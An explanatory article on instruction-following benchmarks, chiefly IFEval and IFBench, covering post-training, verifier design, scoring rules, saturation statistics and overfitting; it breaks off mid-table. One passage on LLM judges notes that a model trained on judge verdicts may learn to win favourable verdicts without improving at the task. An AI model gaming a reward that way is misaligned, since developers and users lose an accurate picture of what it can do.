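# Instruction-following benchmarks: what they measure and what they miss

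## What is instruction following, and how is it trained?

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model (a program that generates text) to do what a user asks in the way the user asks for it. An instruction-following benchmark is a standard test of that ability. It consists of a fixed set of prompts (the texts users type in), a method of grading the responses, and a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model and use them during training to help decide which version to keep.

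Language models learn to follow instructions mostly in post-training, which is all the training that comes after pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* illustrates this with the question of what the capital of France is. A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, because that extends the pattern. A model with some further training replies that the capital is Paris. Both models may have learned the fact in pretraining, but only the second has learned to respond to a question with an answer.

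### Request and constraints

Suppose a tenant types, "Write a letter asking my landlord to repair the heating. Use at most 100 words, mention that it broke on 3 March, and keep the tone friendly." The request is the task, which is to write a letter asking for a repair. The constraints are the stated conditions on the response, here the word limit, the date and the tone.

Constraint satisfaction is how far a response meets the stated conditions, and response quality is how well it answers the request. A response can do well on one and badly on the other. A 140-word letter that would get the heating fixed breaks the length limit, while a friendly 60-word note that says something happened on 3 March but never mentions the heating meets all the constraints and is useless. A test can measure either one without measuring the other.

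### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. For the tenant's prompt, the example would be a good letter of under 100 words. People write some of these responses, but other language models now write many of them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, uses roughly nine million examples, all from 17 public datasets, several of which contain model-written responses.

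The model works through an example response one token at a time. At each position it has the prompt and the earlier tokens of the example, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the actual next token shrinks. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define it over a whole dataset. For a single pair it comes to

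$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example response, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response. The loss for the dataset is the average loss over all its prompt-response pairs. Training lowers that average by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.

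Practitioners usually report the loss per token, which makes it easier to interpret. According to a sample chapter from the handbook *Supervised Fine-Tuning* (No Starch Press, 2026), a loss of 2.3 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.10 on average, and a loss of 1.8 means about 0.165.

The sum in the formula covers the response but not the prompt, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. The RLHF Book notes that the loss function is otherwise the same as in pretraining.

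The formula has no term for constraints. If a letter in the training data exceeds its word limit by five words, the model learns from it just as readily as from a letter that keeps to the limit. The model learns about word limits only because the examples happen to respect them. During SFT, the model also always continues from the example's earlier tokens, never from its own, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, as the No Starch Press chapter points out. A model that has written 80 words of pleasantries may therefore be poorly prepared to finish the letter in another 20.

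In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, the software computes the loss, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The software also saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Chang and colleagues trained for three epochs in batches of 4,096 sequences, which came to 7,112 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so one run produced about 70 versions of the model.

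The loss on the training examples tends to keep falling as training repeats them, so it is a poor guide to how the model will do on new examples. Developers therefore also compute a validation loss, which is the loss on examples kept out of training. When training loss falls and validation loss rises, the model is overfitting, which means it is memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

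### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

SFT gives a model only responses to copy, while preference data also include worse responses, marked as worse. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One explains that molecules in the air scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths. The other mentions "the atmosphere and stuff" and calls it basically physics. An annotator marks the first as better.

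An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses many pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train a separate reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and uses a reference copy of the model to limit how far the new one drifts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the practical gains as simpler implementation and more stable training.

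Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use example responses. The model writes its own responses, a program checks them, and the model receives a reward for each one that passes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and applied the method to mathematics and to precise instruction following. The method suits constraints that a program can check. For one of their later training stages, Chang and colleagues generated 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each, along with a short Python function to check every constraint. One example asks for exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" appearing once. A developer can train a model on the same kind of check that a benchmark later uses to grade it.

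Developers usually start with SFT and apply RLVR late, with DPO in between if they use it. *Tülu 3* used all three in that order. On IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% after SFT, 81.1% after DPO and 82.4% after RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same order for its reasoning model. The model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) went from SFT to a final stage of RLVR, and *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT before RLVR as common practice.

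Some recipes differ. *Limite 1B* (2026) applied DPO early and then alternated reinforcement learning with short rounds of SFT, so some SFT came after reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* has no DPO stage and goes from SFT through several stages of reinforcement learning, ending with RLHF.

### Scoring what a model can do

Validation loss measures how well a model predicts responses written by someone else, so developers must have the model answer questions and grade its answers to find out how good they are.

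For problems with a right answer the common measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy. Generating exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a figure that depends heavily on luck, so evaluators generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate the chance of success on each problem as

$$1 - \frac{(n-c)(n-c-1)\cdots(n-c-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}$$

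The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, are all wrong. Averaging the result over all problems gives pass@k. In *Lecture 12*, Lambert traces the estimator to the paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. If a model solves a problem in 3 attempts out of 10, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.3 and its pass@2 is $1 - (7 \times 6)/(10 \times 9)$, or about 0.53.

The value of $k$ matters when comparing two checkpoints. Reinforcement learning on programming problems raised pass@1 in *Rufus-Air* by 7.3 points and pass@8 by 2.3. Much of the gain seems to have come from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

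Three general benchmarks turn up again and again beside instruction-following scores:

- MMLU tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects.
- GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with word problems at grade-school level.
- AlpacaEval tests the quality of open-ended answers by having a language model compare each one with another model's answer and counting how often it wins.

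Lambert and colleagues list both AlpacaEval and IFEval under instruction following, though AlpacaEval mostly measures response quality and IFEval measures whether responses satisfy constraints. After SFT, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on IFEval but won only 12.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The two percentages are on different scales, so the gap between them means little, but readers still need to check which kind of test a results table labels "instruction following".

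### Three ways of grading

A person, another language model or a short program could grade the tenant's letter. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IFEval, describes the drawbacks of human and model graders.

People can grade everything in the prompt, including whether the letter would persuade a landlord, but they are slow and expensive, and a second group of graders may not agree with the first. This is partly because some instructions are vague. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "write with a funny tone", which sets no clear standard, and two readers could just as easily disagree about whether a letter is friendly. People are good at noticing faults that nobody thought to test for, so the No Starch Press chapter recommends reading the responses to 20 to 50 varied prompts. It also warns that a general impression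 that the model "looks good" is no substitute for a defined measure.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's response. It takes far less time than a panel of people and can check conditions that are hard to write as code. Chang and colleagues describe a user who mentions a shellfish allergy early in a conversation and later asks for dishes; their judge has to determine whether the recommended dishes avoid shellfish. But an LLM judge's grades are only as reliable as the model behind them. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2023, when judges were much weaker than today's, that a judge with serious limitations produces misleading results.

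When a judge's verdict is used as a training reward, the model may learn to get favorable verdicts without getting better at the task. Stronger judges do not remove this risk. Chang and colleagues saw no serious case of it in their instruction-following stage, but they considered the danger real for open-ended quality and put that training stage last to shorten the model's exposure to the risk.

A program can count the words in the letter with very little computation and get the same result every time, which makes it useful to researchers comparing dozens of checkpoints. But the program checks only what its author specified. A word counter passes any letter that is short enough, even if it is about the wrong topic. A search for "3 March" rejects a letter that says "March 3rd", which the landlord would read as the same date. No simple program can determine whether the tone is friendly, so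 a benchmark that relies on programs has to leave such constraints out.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Chang and colleagues used these measurements to choose which of their 70 or so SFT checkpoints to start reinforcement learning from. Training loss fell from 0.84 at the first step to 0.42 by the end of the first epoch and 0.34 by the end of the run, so it would have favoured the last checkpoint. But scores on mathematics, science and instruction-following tests levelled off within the first epoch and afterwards varied only as much as chance would explain. The team chose the checkpoint from step 3,799, a little over halfway through the run. It scored 88.3% on IFEval, and the finished model, after all the later stages, scored 95.4%.

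Developers can also choose among checkpoints from several training runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT on their 32-billion-parameter model four times in parallel, with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The runs took 36 hours, and the team spent about 12 more evaluating the results, merging checkpoints and confirming which one to use.

Small differences in score don't help much in choosing between checkpoints. Lambert reports that repeated runs of IFEval on an unchanged model vary with a standard deviation of 0.88 points, so a one-point lead may be due to chance. Developers still have to choose one, because the next stage of training needs a model to start from.

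## How does a program check whether an instruction was followed?

A verifier is a short program that decides whether a response meets one constraint. To check the 100-word limit on the tenant's letter, a verifier splits the response into words, counts them and compares the total with 100. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2023, consists of 541 prompts and a set of verifiers for the constraints in them. Anyone can download both, run a model on the prompts and get a score without needing a person or another model to judge the responses.

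### The 25 constraint types

Zhou and colleagues call a constraint that a program can check a "verifiable instruction", so an "instruction-level" IFEval score is a per-constraint score. They chose 25 types of these instructions that they thought were easy to verify or common in real applications, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Types | What the constraints ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include certain words; avoid certain words; use a word a set number of times; use a letter a set number of times |
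| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in a named language |
| Length | 4 | Keep to a number of words, sentences or paragraphs; write a set number of paragraphs and start one of them with a given word |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript; include placeholders in square brackets, such as [address] |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use an exact number of bullet points; add a title in double angle brackets; highlight some sections; label a set number of sections; choose one of the listed options; put everything in JSON, a data format |
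| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering; give two responses with six asterisks between them |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only capitals; use only lower case; keep to a set number of fully capitalised words |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase; put the whole response in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Most instruction types have settings that can vary. For example, "at least 400 words" and "less than 300 words" are the same type with different settings, and one verifier checks both.

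Each prompt comes with a list of its constraint types and their settings. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, no commas, and at least three sections highlighted in Markdown, where asterisks around a phrase make it italic or bold. The prompt's list has one entry for each of these three requirements.

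The verifiers use only that list and the response, so the score doesn't depend on whether the summary is accurate, or even about Raymond. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a prompt for a story from a man's perspective that a model can pass by outputting any single letter. The verifiers also ignore any condition missing from the list. When a prompt asks for a poem about church history that is "conversational and specific" and uses the word "fiesta" at least twice, only the count of "fiesta" affects the score.

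The constraints vary a lot in difficulty. One prompt asks for an explanation of at least four sentences in which the letter n appears at least three times, and almost any four English sentences would meet the letter requirement by accident. Writing 300 words without a comma takes care in every sentence. IFEval gives the letter and comma constraints equal weight.

### Writing the prompts

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with the quickest way to build such a test, which would be to attach several constraints to tasks like "write an essay." Some constraints would conflict, such as "five paragraphs" and "fewer than 20 words." And if every word limit were phrased the same way, a good score might only show that a model handled that phrasing well.

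They therefore worked in four steps:

1. They generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each.
2. They gave a language model a few worked examples (a technique called few-shot prompting) and had it pick out illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase the remaining prompts, so that the same constraint appears in different words.
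4. They read the rephrased prompts one by one and edited them by hand.

The resulting 541 prompts contain 834 constraints, an average of about 1.5 each.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), which introduced a reworded version of the benchmark called IFEval++, describes a small number of flawed test cases. One prompt asks for the character "#" at least four times, but the verifier for letter counts accepts only the letters a to z. In other cases, the prompt contradicts the settings behind it, a typo misleads the model, or two constraints can't both be met. A model that did exactly what every prompt asked might therefore not score 100%.

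### Strict and loose checking

Under the strict rule, a verifier runs on the response exactly as the model wrote it, and the constraint either passes or fails.

A program that looks for an exact string can fail a response that met the constraint. This error is called a false negative. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts two asterisks on each side of that sentence to make it bold, a reader would see the correct ending, but the program would report a failure because of the asterisks.

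The loose rule gives the response more chances. It uses three edits:

- remove common Markdown font markers, especially single and double asterisks;
- remove the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:";
- remove the last line, in case it is a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

Each edit can be on or off, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions of the response, including the original. The constraint passes if any version passes the strict check:

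$$\text{loose}(r, c) = \max_{t = 1, \dots, 8} \ \text{strict}(T_t(r), c)$$

Here $r$ is the response, $c$ is the constraint, $T_t$ is the $t$-th combination of edits, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The email about the cake passes once the asterisks are removed. A loose score is never lower than the strict score for the same responses, because the original response is one of the eight versions.

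The loose rule also creates false positives by passing responses that broke the constraint. Suppose the tenant's letter is 108 words long, over the limit of 100, and its 15-word opening line says that the heating broke on 3 March. The letter passes the loose check because it has 93 words without that line, even though the line is part of the letter.

The formula also treats each constraint separately, so different constraints can pass on different versions. The shortened letter meets the word limit but no longer contains the date, while the full letter contains the date but is too long. Both constraints pass under the loose rule, even though no single version satisfies both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem with word counts and recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

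### Four scores

IFEval measures accuracy in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts. Each has a strict and a loose form, which makes four scores.

Suppose a model answers the prompt about Raymond III with the line "Sure, here is the summary:" followed by 340 words with three highlighted sections. The only comma in the response is the one after "Sure".

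| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | Fail | Pass |
| At least three highlighted sections | Pass | Pass |
| At least 300 words | Pass | Pass |
| **Constraints met** | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Prompts met** | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Removing the first line removes the comma, so the response meets all three constraints under the loose rule. If the summary had only two highlighted sections, the response would meet one of the three constraints under the strict rule and two under the loose rule, and it would fail at prompt level under both.

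Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower than instruction-level accuracy because one failed constraint is enough to fail a prompt. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes a prompt with three constraints with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$. Most IFEval prompts have fewer than three constraints, so the drop over the whole benchmark is smaller. With an average of 1.5 constraints per prompt, 95% at instruction level would correspond to about 92% at prompt level.

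Treating a model's failures on different constraints as independent is a fair approximation. In Zhou and colleagues' original test, GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints. If its failures were independent, it would have met every constraint in about 76% of prompts, and it did so in 76.9%.

*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and gives raw counts for both prompts and constraints. With ordinary next-token training, the model passed 380 of 541 prompts (70.2%) and 647 of 834 constraints (77.6%) under the strict rule. It therefore failed 161 prompts and broke 187 constraints, so at least 135 of the failed prompts must have had only one broken constraint.

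Prompt-level and constraint-level scores can rank models differently. In the same study, a method called MTP passed 379 prompts and 644 constraints, while one called Medusa passed 375 prompts and 646 constraints. Both gaps are small, but a table with only one of these scores would still rank one method above the other.

### Which score a report quotes

The choice matters more than one might expect. These are the results for the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 S, a small model from Google:

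| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

GPT-4's highest score is 8.5 points above its lowest, and both describe the same responses.

Researchers don't agree on which of the four scores to report. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) uses prompt-level strict accuracy and calls it the standard metric. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the average of all four and calls that the standard protocol. GPT-4's average would be 81.3%. Inspect Evals also computes this average, which it calls "final accuracy", alongside the separate scores. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses instruction-level loose accuracy, which was the highest of the four scores for both models in 2023.

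Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, so evaluators have to decide whether the verifiers should check that reasoning too. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the default settings of an evaluation suite built for the Olmo models check the reasoning and the answer together. If an instruction forbids commas, a comma in the reasoning could then fail a response whose answer has none. The researchers removed the reasoning and rescored two models on their final answers, which gave 77.6% and 78.2%. They warn that these scores are comparable with each other but not with a published score from the default settings.

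To compare two IFEval scores, a reader needs to know which level, rule and text each evaluator used, because differences in scoring alone may produce a gap of several points.

### From 77% to 95%

Later models have closed most of the gap between GPT-4's 76.9% at prompt level and a perfect score. The highest scores in developers' own 2026 reports are about 95%. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, reported 95.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model released on 24 February 2026.

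Qwen's results table labels the row only "IFEval", so its score of 95.0% could mean 514 of 541 prompts or 792 of 834 constraints. If the score counts constraints, the model probably passed about 92% of prompts. The matching GPT-4 score is then 83.6%, and the gain is much smaller than it would be against GPT-4's prompt-level score of 76.9%.

Other models released around the same time scored almost as well. In the comparison that Alibaba Cloud published with Qwen3.5, the scores were 94.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 93.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 93.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

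The ranking has little to do with model size. Alibaba's largest model in that release, with 397 billion parameters, scored 92.6%, 2.4 points below the 27-billion-parameter model. Qwen also reported 89.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. These scores are weak evidence that the smaller models follow instructions better in general, because developers may have trained some models harder on this kind of constraint, and differences this small can also arise by chance.

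### The ceiling effect

A test has a ceiling effect when nearly all models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Whether IFEval has reached that point depends on how large the gaps between leading models' scores are relative to the uncertainty in those scores.

The 541 prompts are a sample of all the prompts that Zhou and colleagues could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ prompts, the standard error of its score is

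$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{541}} \approx 0.0094$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 1.8 percentage points, in each direction. A score of 95% is therefore compatible with a true rate from roughly 93% to 97%.

This calculation applies to the prompt-level scores. Constraints in the same prompt share a response and may fail together, so the 834 constraints can't be treated as separate observations. When Inspect Evals computes the error for instruction-level scores, it uses clustering, which treats each prompt as the unit of sampling.

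On 541 prompts, a half-point gap between two models is about three prompts. If the errors in their scores were independent, models near 95% would have to differ by about 2.6 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That threshold is too high, because both models answer the same prompts and will often fail the same ones. A fairer method counts only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails.

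Suppose the first model passes ten prompts that the second fails, and the second passes seven that the first fails, so the first leads by three. If the models were equally good, each of those 17 prompts would be like a fair coin toss, and 17 tosses split at least as unevenly as ten to seven about 63% of the time.

A half-point lead is not statistically significant even in the most favourable case, where the higher-scoring model passes every prompt the other passes, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, three prompts on which they differed would all favour the same model a quarter of the time. To reach the 5% level, the higher-scoring model would need to pass six extra prompts and fail none that the other passes, which is a lead of 1.1 points.

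The noise has fallen as scores have risen, but the gaps between leading models have shrunk much faster. The same formula gives plus or minus 3.6 points for GPT-4's 76.9% in 2023, about twice today's figure. But GPT-4 led PaLM 2 S by 34 points, which was too large a gap for noise to explain.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation across 60 benchmarks, including IFEval. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest any model has reached. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, then convert the result, $R$, into a saturation index, $e^{-R^2}$. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation.

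The five highest IFEval scores in Alibaba's February tables range from 93.5% to 95.0%. If these are prompt-level scores, the index is about 0.95, which is very high. It is this high largely because Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of prompts instead of the number itself. They do this so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate their results, but it makes the noise look larger. With all 541 prompts, the index is about 0.32, which they would call moderate. Even then, the 1.5-point gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores is less than the 2.8 points needed for significance.

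Using four times as many IFEval prompts would halve the interval to about 0.9 points, and Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated. But a larger test wouldn't give top models much more room to improve. A model that scores 95% fails only 27 of the current prompts, and some of those may have faulty verifiers or impossible combinations of constraints.

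Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task. That is a reasonable, if incomplete, reading of IFEval, since today's leading models nearly always obey a plainly stated word limit or ban on commas. GPT-4 did so much less reliably in 2023.

Some developers have replaced IFEval with other benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives instruction-following results on IFBench, a newer benchmark with less familiar constraints, and on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) lists five instruction-following benchmarks, none of which is IFEval. In August 2026, Qwen dropped IFEval from its main results for Qwen3.8-27B and listed only IFBench, six months after reporting 95.0% on IFEval for the earlier model of the same size. But *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report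 on a family of open models, still includes IFEval, along with IFBench and a multi-turn test called Multi-IF.

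## Does a near-perfect score carry over to unfamiliar constraints?

Developers have been able to study IFEval's 25 constraint types since 2023. A model that scores 95% may have learned to follow exact instructions of any kind, or only those 25 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with a new set of constraints, to help distinguish between these possibilities.

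### Fifty-eight new constraints

IFBench has 58 constraint types in seven categories. Its developers asked other people which constraints they had tried with language models, wrote more to cover skills such as counting and copying, and kept those that a short Python program could check.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Use at least a set number of different conjunctions |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
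| Words | Use only words whose lengths are prime numbers |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a set number of words longer than the last |
| Format | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Copy | Copy out the words between two numbered positions |
| Custom | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one per line |

Most of the 300 prompts combine one or two constraints with a real user's request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The team used only requests that had been left out of WildChat's public release. A model was therefore unlikely to have seen either the request or the constraints in training. Annotators checked that the two were compatible, so that a rule about code, for example, was never paired with a request for a summary. The custom prompts are complete without an added request.

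IFBench has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model gets the request and the constraint together. In the rewrite setting, it gets a conversation in which a user has already received an answer and now wants it changed to meet a constraint. The tenant might ask for the finished letter again with every word on a new line. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the team had trained scored 45.9% in the single-turn setting and 71.7% in the rewrite setting. The settings use different prompts, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Still, readers comparing scores need to know which setting each one refers to.

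### From below 50% to 83%

In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, as did the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. Meanwhile, some models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval.

Scores have risen a long way since then. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published results from Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation that tests AI models:

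| Developer | Models | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 | 82.9%, 81.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 78.0%, 77.2%, 77.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 75.9%, 73.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

By November the top score had barely moved. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a page of current results, listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, about one question ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, which had 82.9%.

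These scores are not exactly comparable with the 2025 ones. Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at 294 single-turn questions and reports prompt-level accuracy under the loose rule, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Pyatkin and colleagues computed both strict and loose accuracy but mostly don't say which one they are reporting. Different evaluators can also get different results for the same model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 50%, at least a few points below Artificial Analysis' figure. Differences of that size are too small to explain a rise from below 50% to 83%.

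In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, saying it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". Five weeks earlier, Ai2 had written that IFBench had not saturated. The May scores support Ai2's view, since the models in the table were up to 29 points apart. But the models' order in the table had little to do with general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the bottom, although it was near the top of the Intelligence Index.

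### Overfitting, or a harder test?

Pyatkin and colleagues concluded from the 2025 gap that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning that the models had become good at a short list of constraints without learning to handle others.

The gap alone doesn't establish this, because the team also set out to make IFBench challenging. Writing only in words whose lengths are prime numbers is hard for anyone, and a model that had never practised IFEval's constraints would probably still score lower on IFBench. A cleaner test would use new constraints that are no harder than IFEval's. A few of IFBench's constraints might work, such as a range for the number of words, but the published results give scores only for whole categories.

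The team's training experiments are more informative, because in those they controlled which constraints the models had practised.

### Training on constraints

For these experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types with verifiers, a set they call IFTrain. They took requests from a public SFT dataset and attached constraints from IFTrain, IFEval or both, using a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

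They then trained models with RLVR, using 16 responses to each prompt. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward for a response is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the verifier's result for constraint $i$, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The multiplier $m_i$ and the weight $w_i$ set how much that constraint counts. If both are 1 for every constraint, the tenant's letter gets one point for keeping to the word limit, one for mentioning 3 March, and none for a friendly tone.

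The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the 16 rewards and makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If all 16 responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ties are less likely when a prompt has several constraints, because a response can meet some and miss others. This may help explain why the team got better results by training on up to five or six constraints per prompt, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

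The main experiment started from the DPO checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The table compares the result with Tülu 3's ordinary training stages.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8% | 20.7% | 52.1 |
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 55.6 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4% | 28.9% | 53.5 |
| After DPO and the new training | 92.2% | 44.6% | 47.6 |

The gap stayed at a little over 50 points through the ordinary stages and then narrowed. If overfitting to IFEval accounted for most of the gap, it should have widened as the IFEval score rose. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on the other. Tülu 3's developers had also used SFT data aimed at this skill, so even the model in the first row had already been trained on it.

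The new training clearly helped with constraints outside IFEval, although it lowered some of the model's other scores.

### How far the training carries over

In one set of experiments, the team trained on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's own. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval constraints used. Some of the gain on IFEval therefore came from training on its particular constraints, which is the paper's most direct support for the overfitting claim.

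The second set of experiments kept the constraint types the same and changed the numbers in them. For "at most N sentences", the team could train with limits from 20 to 40 and test with limits from 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

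The models apparently learned something narrower than counting sentences and stopping in time, a skill that should work for any limit. But a limit of 30 sentences may also give little practice in being brief, because many answers are already shorter than that.

The team also tried leaving one category of constraint out of training at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference. This is probably because the starting model had most to learn about length and keywords. It already met 94.2% of format constraints and 82.9% of letter-case constraints, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. Training on the other categories didn't make up for leaving out length or keywords.

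Training in one setting didn't fully carry over to the other either. The Qwen model that scored 45.9% on single-turn prompts after training on them scored only 34.7% when trained on rewrites alone. Training on a mixture of both raised its single-turn score to 54.8% and slightly improved its results on rewrites as well.

The choice of training method affected IFEval scores more than IFBench scores. The team trained the same starting model with DPO and with GRPO, using the same prompts and verifiers. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). With 300 prompts, the IFBench difference is well within the noise.

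Models ranked differently on IFEval and IFBench. The team applied the new training to three base models and to post-trained versions of them.

| Model family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from post-trained | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tülu 3) | 88.2% | 92.2% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 53.7% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4% | 74.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |

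In each family, the post-trained version scored higher than the base version on IFEval but lower on IFBench. The IFBench difference for OLMo 2 is small enough to be chance, but the other two are eight and nearly ten points. A developer who chose between the versions by IFEval score would have picked the one that was worse at unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base versions to reason before answering, and they attribute the higher IFBench scores to that reasoning.

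### How unfamiliar is IFBench?

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the IFTrain and IFBench lists separate, but some entries are very similar.

| IFTrain (for training) | IFBench (for testing) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
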